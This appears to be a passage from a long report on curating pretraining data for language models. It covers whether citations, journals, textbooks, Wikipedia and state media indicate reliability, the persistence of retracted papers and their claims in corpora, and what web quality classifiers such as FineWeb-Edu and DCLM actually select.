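A builder can't repeat every study, so one shortcut is to keep only the papers that other researchers cite most. This may favour less reliable papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared 80 papers from three replication projects and found that those that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that succeeded. The gap didn't close after the failures became public. In a sample of later articles citing the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, though they couldn't test this with their data.

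In their blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), Carol Ting and Andrew Gelman object to classifying papers as replicable or non-replicable by whether one new study passed a significance threshold. They also criticise the press release for reporting 153 more citations as "153 times more". A reader commented that replicators may have picked famous papers that already looked doubtful. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy anticipated this and used only projects with objective rules for selecting papers.

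The size of the sample is a bigger problem. *Revised* (2019) analysed 99 papers from the 2015 psychology project and found that those that replicated had about 8% fewer citations, a difference well within chance. Dougherty and Horne examined 190 replication attempts, 42% of them successful, and their data favoured "no relation" between citations and success by 13 to 1. In other fields, reproducible work may even be cited more. In *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*, models from 2013 to 2020 whose results could be reproduced had 3.4 more citations on average. A high citation count is therefore probably not a sign that a paper is unreliable, but it isn't a useful reason to choose the paper either.

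Citations seem to fall only slightly after a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated an average decline of 14%. *Citations Before and After Successful and Failed Replications* covers 98 papers and estimates a drop of 5% to 9%, which could be due to chance. It reports that fewer than 3% of the articles citing the original study also cited the replication. A corpus of journal articles can therefore repeat a doubtful finding many times for each mention of the failed replication.

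Journal prestige is a slightly better guide for some kinds of error. Baethge and Jergas found somewhat fewer misquotations in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal's papers. Dougherty and Horne found about 4 significance errors per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals and just under 2 in the highest, with most of the improvement near the bottom of the scale. But papers in prestigious journals were no more likely to replicate, and may have been less likely to. Someone choosing training data could reasonably use impact factor to drop the weakest journals, but not to choose among the rest.

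Choosing sources by field works no better. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, another SCORE analysis, education had the highest replication rate (63%) but the lowest reproduction rate (25%), which is how often researchers could get the original result from the original data. Economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). Some of these estimates come from very few papers. Other possible signs of credibility typically had a correlation of only 0.08 with any of these measures.

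The Center for Open Science reports that groups of people in SCORE predicted whether findings would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. A model builder could therefore pay experts to assess a few hundred important papers, but has no comparable method for the millions in a large corpus.

### Textbooks

Textbooks mostly report findings that researchers have already discussed for years, so they should contain fewer fragile claims. *Supplemental File for What Do Undergraduates Learn About Human Intelligence?* lists the errors that Warne, Astle and Hill found in 29 introductory psychology textbooks. They checked only what the books teach about intelligence, comparing it with research summaries that experts widely support.

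According to Utah Valley University's *New UVU Research Examines Inaccuracies in Psychology Textbooks*, 23 of the 29 psychology textbooks examined contained at least one inaccuracy. Mad in America's *Psychology Textbooks Promote Misinformation About Intelligence* reports that the books contained 43 inaccurate statements, 129 statements of questionable accuracy and 51 logical fallacies. Some books, for instance, argued that intelligence can't exist because psychologists have several theories of it.

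Although 79% of the textbooks contained errors, the average was about 1.5 clearly inaccurate statements per book. If each book made 200 factual statements about intelligence (an invented figure), the 43 inaccurate ones would be 0.7% of the total, and adding the questionable ones would raise this to 3%. A model learns from every sentence, so the share of wrong statements matters more than the share of books with an error.

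Intelligence is also a contentious subject, and the errors tended to play down the importance of intelligence and intelligence tests. A chemistry textbook, or even the chapter on vision in the same psychology textbook, might be much more accurate. The researchers expected some mistakes because nobody can be an expert on all of psychology. If that is the main cause of the errors, a model builder should prefer specialist textbooks to introductory ones.

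Warne and colleagues also measured agreement with expert opinion, which is not quite the same as truth.

### Encyclopaedias

Checking Wikipedia for contradictions avoids part of this problem. If one article gives 1912 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1913, we know at least one is wrong without consulting an outside authority. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) presents CLAIRE, a system that uses language models to find such conflicts across Wikipedia. It also presents a browser extension that shows readers possible conflicts, and WikiCollide, a dataset of examples from English Wikipedia.

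Counting contradictions gives a minimum number of errors, because an error contradicts nothing if it appears in only one article or if every article repeats it. Some apparent contradictions are not real, for instance when one article gives a city's population within its official limits and another includes its suburbs.

Wikipedia's errors matter out of proportion to their number, because developers train models on it, let models retrieve from it, and check test answers against it, as with most of SimpleQA.

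### State media

Some publishers owe their authority to political power. A national news agency has professional editors, a formal style and official standing, so a rule that favours official publishers would probably include it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and traces how much of this material reaches the web text used for training. Among English-language state media pages, the share from editorially controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media can also be a large part of the web text in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur, where they supply 17.8% of all web data.

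The same study found that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea. A model builder who accepts official sources from both countries gets two incompatible accounts, but using only one country's sources gives a consistent account that may be false. The study takes its question about influence on models from *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues.

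Agreement between many pages is little evidence for a claim where the law punishes disagreement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, gives this as a reason for filtering Russian-language text on certain topics. It argues that what remains on the Russian-language web reflects legal suppression of other views, and cites the European Union's bans on several Russian state outlets since March 2022 and a Latvian regulator's decisions to block related websites.

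That approach replaces one government's judgement with the judgements of others. This may well be an improvement, since the Latvian regulator doesn't control what other publishers write about the war. But these decisions are about who controls an outlet, not whether a particular article is true, and a state news agency can still report football results reliably.

### Are unvetted pages any better?

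None of these studies checked ordinary web pages in the same way, so they can't show how much more accurate authoritative text is. There are still good reasons to expect a large advantage on most questions. Replication projects test new findings, where even experts are often unsure. People more often ask about settled matters, such as how vaccines work or when a war ended, and textbooks and encyclopaedias have had many chances to correct their mistakes about these. Medical texts also tend to correct popular myths that careless web pages repeat, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

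Replacing journals with web pages does not remove the doubtful findings either. A blog post about a psychology experiment usually depends on the journal article, so it repeats the article's errors and may leave out its caveats.

The size of the benefit depends on the subject, as two examples with invented percentages show. If 3% of statements about basic chemistry were false in textbooks and 10% were false on unvetted web pages, replacing the pages with textbooks would remove 70% of the false statements. If 40% of claims about new psychology findings were false in both journals and web pages, replacing the pages with journal papers would not reduce the number of false claims. Model developers have most to gain from textbooks and reference works on settled subjects, and can expect much less from adding individual research papers.

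| Source | Who vets it | Measured error | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals, social and behavioural sciences | Editors and reviewers, before publication | 51% of 164 papers failed to replicate | How many of the failed claims are false |
| Journals, laboratory biology in Brazil | Editors and reviewers, before publication | 80% of 45 experiments failed to replicate | How many replications were too small or faulty |
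| Medical texts, statements about cited sources | Mostly editors and reviewers | 16.9% wrong in some way, 8.0% seriously | Whether the statement is true despite the bad citation |
| Journals, significance tests in behavioural and brain sciences | Editors and reviewers, before publication | About 1.5% of tests, in 12.6% of articles | Whether the article's main claim still holds |
| Introductory psychology textbooks, on intelligence | Authors and publishers | About 1.5 inaccurate statements per book; 23 of 29 books affected | The share of all statements that are wrong |
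| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors, mostly after publication | At least one error for each real contradiction | Errors that no other article contradicts |
| State media | Editors, often under government control | Studies measured prevalence and control, not error | How often the articles are false |

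## Removing retracted papers, and why their claims stay in the corpus

A builder who includes journals in a corpus knows that some papers are wrong but usually can't tell which ones. Retracted papers are the main exception. In 2026 the database of Retraction Watch, a not-for-profit that tracks retractions, listed over 66,000. Deleting retracted papers takes little work and is hard to object to. But it removes fewer false claims than one might expect, because the same claims also appear in later papers, reviews, guidelines and encyclopaedia articles.

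### Matching documents to the retraction records

Most journal papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers usually register with an organisation called Crossref. Crossref publishes the retractions that publishers report to it and also distributes the Retraction Watch database. With both sets of records, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Keep the entries for retractions and set aside corrections and expressions of concern, which are editors' warnings that a paper may have problems.
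2. Delete every document whose DOI matches that of a retracted paper. Leave the retraction notices in the corpus, since they state that the paper is no longer valid.
3. Search the remaining documents for the same titles, to find preprints (versions that authors post before publication) and copies that have lost their DOI.
4. Search for long passages shared with the deleted papers, to find copies under a different title.
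5. Check a random sample of the matches by hand.
6. Repeat all of this with new records before the next training run.

Checking a corpus against only one list of retractions can leave retracted papers in it. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, searched three databases for retracted papers on microRNAs, short molecules that help control genes. They found 887, of which Retraction Watch labelled 766 as retractions. A corpus builder using only Retraction Watch would have missed about 14% of them.

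In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers by title and year in peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers for training language models. Gracia left out short titles and titles shared by several papers because they produce false matches. Of 150 matches checked, 145 were correct. Gracia estimates that peS2o contains about 12,200 of the retracted papers, about a third of those searched for, and that for 79% of these, nothing in the corpus mentions the retraction. The exact figures are uncertain because a single AI model did the checking and an earlier check fell short of its target. However, only a very large error would change the conclusion that the corpus contains thousands of retracted papers.

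Matching by title also deletes some good papers. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) mentions a paper whose authors retracted it and seem to have replaced it with a corrected version under the same title. A title match would remove both versions.

Matching by DOI makes the opposite mistake when another journal republishes a retracted paper. In 2013 a journal retracted a well-known paper linking genetically modified maize to tumours in rats, because the study had too few animals to support a conclusion. A different journal republished it in 2014 under a second DOI. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) found 17 citations from 2015 and 2016 to the republished version, 87% of them favourable.

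A retracted paper's claims aren't always false. Among the papers Gracia matched, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review for 22%, and falsified or invented data for 7%. But they cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a plagiarised paper can be as accurate as its source. A builder could try to keep the plagiarised and duplicate papers, but Shepperd and Yousefi found little or no public explanation for 56% of retractions in computer science. Deleting every retracted paper is simpler, and the corpus loses little because the original of a copied paper is often still there.

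### What the records leave out

Retraction records cover only the problems that someone found and a journal acted on. In June 2021 a Chinese government committee on research integrity published its findings on seven papers. Journals had already retracted three of them and retracted a fourth a year later. Zhu and colleagues found no notice of any kind for the other three, although the committee had accused their authors of offences such as fabricating data and had required them to retract the papers.

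A low retraction rate is poor evidence that a publisher has published few bad papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counted 46,087 retractions and found that publishers' rates ranged from 3.97 to 320 per 10,000 papers. One publisher's papers are unlikely to be 80 times worse than another's, so much of the gap probably comes from how hard each publisher looks for problems and whether it retracts papers in bulk.

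Retractions also come late. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a study known as VITALITY, collected 1,330 retracted clinical trials. The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and for a quarter of the trials it was at least seven and a half years. If these delays are typical, half of the trials that journals will eventually retract won't have been retracted 21 months after publication, so no list of retractions can include them by then. The real delays are probably longer, because the data can't include trials that journals haven't retracted yet. Retractions come faster in computer science, after a median of 68 days.

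A journal usually labels its own copy of a retracted paper, but other copies circulate without the label. Shepperd and Yousefi looked up 120 retracted computer science papers and found a median of three online versions per paper and a maximum of 18. Only 98 of the 120 papers had a clear label on at least one version. A web crawl collects the copies that are free to read, which often come from university archives or preprint servers that may not have added the label.

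### Later papers that cite a retracted one

Removing every retracted paper from a corpus still leaves the documents that repeat those papers' claims. In 2012 a journal retracted a paper on how wine affects proteins linked to long life, because its authors had manipulated images. Bar-Ilan and Halevi quote a later article that cites it for the statement that "red wine upregulates the protein expression of sirtuin".

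The sentence is also hard to find. Gracia checked 3,001 papers in peS2o and found a reference list in only three, so a builder can't search the corpus for papers that cite a retracted one. An outside citation index, such as OpenAlex, can supply the missing citations. In that index, 53% of a random sample of retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, but one paper had 637.

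*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) is the largest study of how such citations are worded. It covers 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and 48,134 sentences or table cells citing them in open-access articles. Of these, 28,439 came from before the year of retraction, 6,412 from that year and 13,252 from later years.

Hsiao and Schneider then looked for signs that the authors of the later sentences knew about the retraction. They searched for words such as "retract" and "withdrawn" in the sentence and in the five sentences on either side, and for citations of the retraction notice. They read each candidate to discard phrases such as "neurite retraction" and "withdrawal symptoms". If one sentence in an article acknowledged the retraction, they counted all of that article's sentences about the retracted paper. Even with this generous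 rule, only 722 of the 13,252 later sentences (5.4%) acknowledged it. The number of silent sentences for each acknowledging one is

$$\frac{13{,}252 - 722}{722} \approx 17, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{12{,}530 + 28{,}439}{722} \approx 57$$

when the sentences from before the retraction are included. The second figure is closer to what a corpus contains, because older articles stay in it unchanged.

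Neither figure is a ratio of false statements to true ones, because some of the sentences cite a retracted paper only for its method, and others cite a paper retracted for plagiarism. But only about 5% of the later sentences were in methods sections, while 61% were in introductions and discussions, where authors mostly cite findings.

One likely explanation is that many authors cite papers they don't know well. In *On the Shoulders of Fallen Giants*, Woo and Walsh studied citations to 2,123 retracted papers and found that 38% to 44% of those citations came after the retraction. These later citations came more often from distant fields, and the pattern was much stronger for papers in high-status journals. Authors outside the field seem to rely on the journal's name, as a corpus builder does when choosing authoritative sources.

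### Evidence that retraction works

Retraction reduces citations to some extent. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of 250 retracted papers, 240 of which received fewer citations after retraction than in an equal period before it. This comparison overstates the effect of retraction because most papers attract fewer citations as they age. Zhu and colleagues compared a sample of retracted microRNA papers with similar papers from the same journals and months. The odds of having more citations after the retraction than before were 38% lower for the retracted papers, but the number of citations after the retraction did not differ significantly between the two groups.

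Some retractions are much better known. The best example is Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which the journal retracted in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. The table combines results from Zhu and colleagues with those that Hsiao and Schneider measured or collected from other studies.

| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share acknowledging the retraction |
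|---|---|---|
| microRNA papers (sample of 87) | 478 | 4.0% |
| Biomedical papers in PubMed | 13,252 sentences | 5.4% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Wakefield's paper, 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% |
| Wakefield's paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

People are far more likely to ask a chatbot about vaccines and autism than about a microRNA in liver cancer. The scientific literature may therefore contain enough warnings to outweigh a retracted paper on the questions that matter most to the public. Obscure retracted papers are the bigger problem for a builder, and they mostly affect answers to specialists' questions.

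### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Systematic reviews gather all the trials on a question and often pool their results in a calculation called a meta-analysis. Doctors generally trust these reviews more than any single trial, so they are an obvious choice for a curated corpus. VITALITY measured how much retracted trials had affected such reviews.

The 1,330 retracted trials had 82,398 citations in Google Scholar and Scopus. Among the citing papers, Xu and colleagues found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of the trials. Only 312 of the trials appeared in these reviews. Xu and colleagues reproduced 3,902 of the 4,095 affected meta-analyses exactly as published, then removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results.

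The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, for instance from favouring a treatment to favouring the alternative. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. These percentages allow for the same trials and reviews appearing many times, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. About 79% kept both their direction and their significance. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with 10 studies as for those with 20 or more. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial.

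Xu and colleagues classed 218 meta-analyses from 68 reviews as seriously distorted. In these, the effect reversed direction and either changed in significance or remained significant. They found that 157 guideline documents, most from national or international medical associations, drew on the 68 reviews.

A guideline can use a distorted review without relying on the distorted result. One of the reviews compared droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to feel nauseous than those on granisetron. Journals have retracted 16 of those trials, and the other three show no clear difference. A 2014 guideline drew on the review but didn't use this comparison. Xu and colleagues did not count how many of the 157 documents contain a recommendation that is now wrong.

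A builder who deleted only the 1,330 trial reports would leave the 847 reviews and 157 guideline documents in the corpus, along with the other papers that made those 82,398 citations, an average of 62 per trial. Searching for the trials' titles would not reliably find the affected text, because a review's conclusion usually gives the pooled result without naming the trials.

Deleting all 847 reviews would throw away much sound evidence. Deleting only the 68 seriously affected ones would be better, but identifying them took 60 trained student volunteers to copy out the data behind each meta-analysis and three specialists to repeat the calculations. A builder can reuse their list for trials, but would need similar work for other kinds of study.

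Authors rarely correct reviews that relied on retracted work. Shepperd and Yousefi cite an experiment in which researchers emailed authors whose papers had cited retracted work. A year later, only nine of the 88 papers had a published notice about the retraction. More care by authors would not have prevented most of the problem, because 62% of the reviews in VITALITY came out before journals retracted any of the trials in them.

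### How repeated citation makes a claim look established

Suppose one small experiment supports a claim. Three reviews mention the claim, and ten different papers later cite each review for it. The corpus now contains 34 statements of the claim but only one experiment, and deleting the report of the experiment leaves 33 statements. During pretraining, each statement makes the model more likely to output the claim, even if the statement adds no new evidence.

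The wording of a claim often becomes more confident as later papers repeat it. The first report might conclude that a protein "may" damage muscle, while a review a few years later states that it does and cites the report. Authors also tend to cite studies that support a claim and neglect those that don't. Steven Greenberg (2009) called such processes citation distortion, and *Micropublications*, a proposal for linking each scientific claim to its evidence, describes them as common and unaddressed.

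This can happen without anyone being dishonest. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls giving talks that cited three twin studies, all of which found strong genetic effects on children's language disorders. For a year or two, the researcher left out a fourth study, from 2005, that had found something very different. The researcher had worked with its authors but noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

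*Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a study from an intermediate paper but cite only the original. Ten papers written this way look like ten independent readings of the study, but all ten may rely on the same summary.

Some papers repeat a retracted paper's claims without citing it. Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted for falsified data. According to Hsiao and Schneider's summary, 35 later papers described the trial's methods or results, and another 161 cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 used information from the retracted trial without citing it. A corpus builder who searched for the trial's title, its DOI and every paper citing it would miss all 23.

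### Beta-blockers before surgery

One doubtful result that reached official advice concerned beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. In 1999 a Dutch team published DECREASE I, a trial in 112 patients who were about to have major blood vessel surgery and whose hearts had shown poor blood flow under stress. According to *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery*, some patients took the beta-blocker bisoprolol, starting at least a week before surgery, and the rest had standard care. Of those on bisoprolol, 3.4% died of heart problems or had a heart attack, compared with 34% of the others. The team stopped the trial early because the difference was so large.

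American safety bodies soon adopted the practice. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the US government, called it a clear opportunity to improve safety. The National Quality Forum put it on a list of 30 safe practices, and other bodies made it a measure of hospital quality. The agency's 2001 report ranked it second among practices for preventing deaths from surgery, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*.

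In a 2007 guideline, the two main American heart associations recommended beta-blockers. *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery* says the guideline was based on retrospective analyses and two small trials, so by then the claim did not depend on DECREASE alone.

A much larger trial, POISE, reported its results in 2008. Its 8,351 patients took either a placebo or another beta-blocker, metoprolol. Metoprolol reduced heart attacks but increased strokes and deaths. Suspicions of falsified data later discredited the DECREASE trials, and *Effect of Perioperative β-Blockers on Pulmonary Complications among Patients* states that the first one included fabricated data. The government agency stopped recommending beta-blockers for all surgical patients in 2013. In 2014 the heart associations advised doctors to continue the drugs in patients who already took them, to consider them for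 some higher-risk patients, and not to start them on the day of surgery.

Papers still cite the earlier results. In 2020, *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* rated DECREASE trials II to VI as having a high risk of bias. But a year later, *Effects of short-term bisoprolol on perioperative myocardial injury* still said that DECREASE IV "has demonstrated" a result in patients on bisoprolol.

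Deleting every report of the DECREASE trials would still leave the 2001 government report, the list of safe practices and the 2007 guideline in the corpus. A rule favouring authoritative sources would select all three because they are official documents. Deleting everything favourable to beta-blockers would be hard to justify, though, since part of the question is still open. POISE used a high dose without building up to it, and the nationwide cohort study found fewer deaths after hip fracture surgery among patients taking the drugs.

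### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles also cite retracted research. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the paper was retracted and another 20.1% afterwards without mentioning the retraction. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

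The problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a warning in the article's text. Shi and colleagues didn't count warnings that appeared only in the reference list. This makes their measure useful to corpus builders, because converting an article to plain text often drops the reference list and any warning in it.

Citations to heavily cited papers took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* also reports large differences by subject, with a median correction time of 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and over seven years in the life sciences.

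Retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers that Wikipedia cites. Laura Kurek, who researches Wikipedia's editors, told Retraction Watch that the encyclopaedia "eventually gets it right". Shi replied that the low percentage only reflects how rare retractions are in science. Both are right, but Kurek's figure is more useful for judging the whole corpus, because it suggests that retracted papers account for a very small part of Wikipedia's errors.

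A builder can also correct this problem faster than the editors do. A program called RetractionBot checks Wikipedia's references against the Retraction Watch database and flags matches, and Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected flagged citations sooner. A builder could run the same check on a downloaded copy of Wikipedia, before removing the reference lists, to find which sentences to delete or rewrite.

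### Licensed archives

Developers also obtain scientific papers by contract. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog about scholarly publishing, reported that several publishers were licensing their content as training data, and it announced a public tracker of the deals. In July 2024, Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million agreement that gave Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 journals.

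One argument from library and information science is that such licensing deals carry retracted papers directly into training corpora. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally adds a notice and keeps the paper in its archive. A publisher that licenses the whole archive therefore includes every retracted paper unless it removes them, and it has little reason to, since filtering costs money and makes the product smaller. Labels on web pages and alerts in databases warn human readers, but those warnings don't automatically reach a training program.

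This is plausible, but it relies on the absence of publicly disclosed filtering, not on an inspection of the files. Developers may filter the papers themselves, and an archive with a DOI for each paper would be much easier to clean than copies scattered across the web.

### Whether models learn the retracted claims

Gracia's count shows that one training corpus contains retracted papers, and citation studies show that other papers repeat their claims. Tian and Rizoiu's results with the bushfire posts make it reasonable to infer that models learn false claims from this text, but those posts were far more concentrated than a few thousand papers in a large corpus.

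Gracia tested a similar inference for European Union law and found no effect. A public legal corpus contains many passages in uncorrected form. A model trained on legal text that included this corpus preferred the uncorrected version in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the model it was built from. The result may not apply to retracted science, whose claims are more memorable than a wrong word in a regulation.

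Asking models about retractions doesn't settle the question either. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) found that three open models denied the retraction in over 80% of cases, but a model that never saw the retraction notice could deny it without having learned the paper's claims.

A direct test would compare three versions of the same model. The first would be trained on the full corpus, the second on the corpus without the retracted papers, and the third on the corpus without those papers or the reviews, guidelines and other text that repeat their claims. If the second model gave as many false answers about those claims as the first, and the third gave fewer, the repetitions would be the main source of the errors. Removing retracted papers by matching their DOIs would then do little to make a model more truthful.

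## Filtering web text by quality: what the filters select and what they discard

Retraction records help only with journal papers, but most pretraining text comes from web pages. Developers rely on quality filters because there are far too many pages for people to read. A strict filter can discard about 98% of the raw text in a web crawl, so its definition of quality largely determines what the model learns from.

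### How a classifier scores a web page

The usual method needs only a small amount of trusted text:

1. Collect a trusted set of documents that the builder considers good, such as encyclopaedia articles or books.
2. Draw a random sample of about the same size from the web crawl.
3. Convert each document to numbers, either by counting its words and short phrases or with a small language model that gives similar numbers to documents with similar meanings.
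4. Train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the trusted documents from the web documents.
5. Run the classifier on every page in the crawl. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the page's quality score.
6. Choose a cut-off, such as the top 10% of pages, and discard the rest.

None of these steps checks whether a document is true. The classifier learns which words, topics and styles are more common in the trusted set than on the web. For GPT-3, OpenAI's trusted set consisted of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

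Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple and Oxford, worked out what such a score rewards. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of documents from each set, the score of a document $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x) + p_{LQ}(x)}$$

where $p_{HQ}(x)$ is the document's probability in the trusted ("high-quality") set and $p_{LQ}(x)$ is its probability in the web ("low-quality") set. Dividing top and bottom by $p_{LQ}(x)$ shows that the ranking depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A document can therefore score well by being rare on the web, even if it is also fairly unusual in the trusted set.

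Suppose the trusted set is Wikipedia and the crawl contains these two invented documents:

| Document | Probability in Wikipedia | Probability on the web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography of a footballer | 8 in a million | 4 in a million | 0.67 |
| Explanation of a theorem in topology | 2 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 0.95 |

The biography is four times as typical of Wikipedia, but the theorem scores higher because pages like it are so rare elsewhere. With a cut-off of 0.9, the filter keeps only the theorem.

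The formula also makes false claims hard to catch. If a health page warns that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a copy is edited to say that it doesn't, the two pages get nearly the same score because they share nearly all their words.

### Exam gains from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

Two public datasets from 2024 supported the use of these filters. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, and FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection from it. They had a language model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, instead of using a trusted set. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those grades, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages with a predicted grade of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

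They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC from 46% to 57%. These scores are low by current standards, but the comparison is fair because the models differed only in their training data.

Penedo and colleagues did not test truthfulness. Their benchmarks cover school knowledge, common sense and everyday reasoning. The grading instructions didn't ask about accuracy either. They award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, so a well-organised lesson containing a popular myth could get full marks. Penedo and colleagues also told the grading model to focus on primary and middle school material, because they didn't want it to favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. A builder looking for authoritative sources might want exactly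 those pages. (The model trained on FineWeb-Edu still predicted scientific papers better than the one trained on FineWeb.)

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments on text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The best filter, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, kept the top 10% of pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the filtered text, plus some code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU. The best earlier model with public training data had scored 57% with more computing power. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train as the DCLM model.

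The choice of trusted set made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained otherwise identical classifiers on different trusted sets, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pages each classifier selected. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Trusted set | Average score |
|---|---|
| Examples of instructions and answers for chatbots, plus popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 |
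| Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 |
| Web pages popular on Reddit | 34.7 |

A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, an existing web dataset that used only simple cleaning rules, scored 36.9. Using Wikipedia to define quality therefore gave no clear benefit on these tasks, while using chatbot examples and forum posts gave a substantial one. The chatbot examples and forum posts explain things in answer to a question, as many benchmarks require.

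Other signs of authority did no better. In a test with smaller models, Li and colleagues kept the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links. The score fell from 27.5 to 26.1. They also replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This raised the score by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the remaining web text was loosely filtered, but lowered it by 1.2 points when that text came from their best filter. They say they couldn't properly examine variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be partly noise.

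Li and colleagues judged their datasets mainly by MMLU and by averages over 22 and 53 tasks, so their gains don't show whether the models became more truthful.

### Quality scores and factual reliability

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether quality scores reflect factual reliability. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), although samples this large would normally reveal even a fairly small difference.

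Some of the false articles scored very high. One, which scored 0.93, alleged that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death by pushing food shops to turn them away. Another, which scored 0.98, put "pandemic" in scare quotes and accused the global elite of wanting to cull the population. Both are written like news, and news sites supply much of the web text in this filter's trusted set.

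A weakness of the test is that it uses ratings of whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles, such as football results. The two groups of articles are therefore more alike than they would be if sorted by individual claims. The result also covers only one filter. A classifier trained on medical textbooks might better separate good health pages from bad ones, though it would still have to rely on their language.

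The quality score largely measures topic. Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign learners. The average score was 0.74 for essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and 0.05 for essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group. The quality scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the grades human examiners gave the essays.

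The filter also discards some people's writing more than others'. Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and found that articles from larger schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas got somewhat higher scores. These background factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style also mattered. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher out of 100 than pieces about food, and articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. An interview with a student about to graduate scored 0.001. A filter with almost any cut-off would drop that interview and keep the article about culling the population, even though there is no obvious reason to doubt what the student said.

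### Why filtered text can drift away from the trusted set

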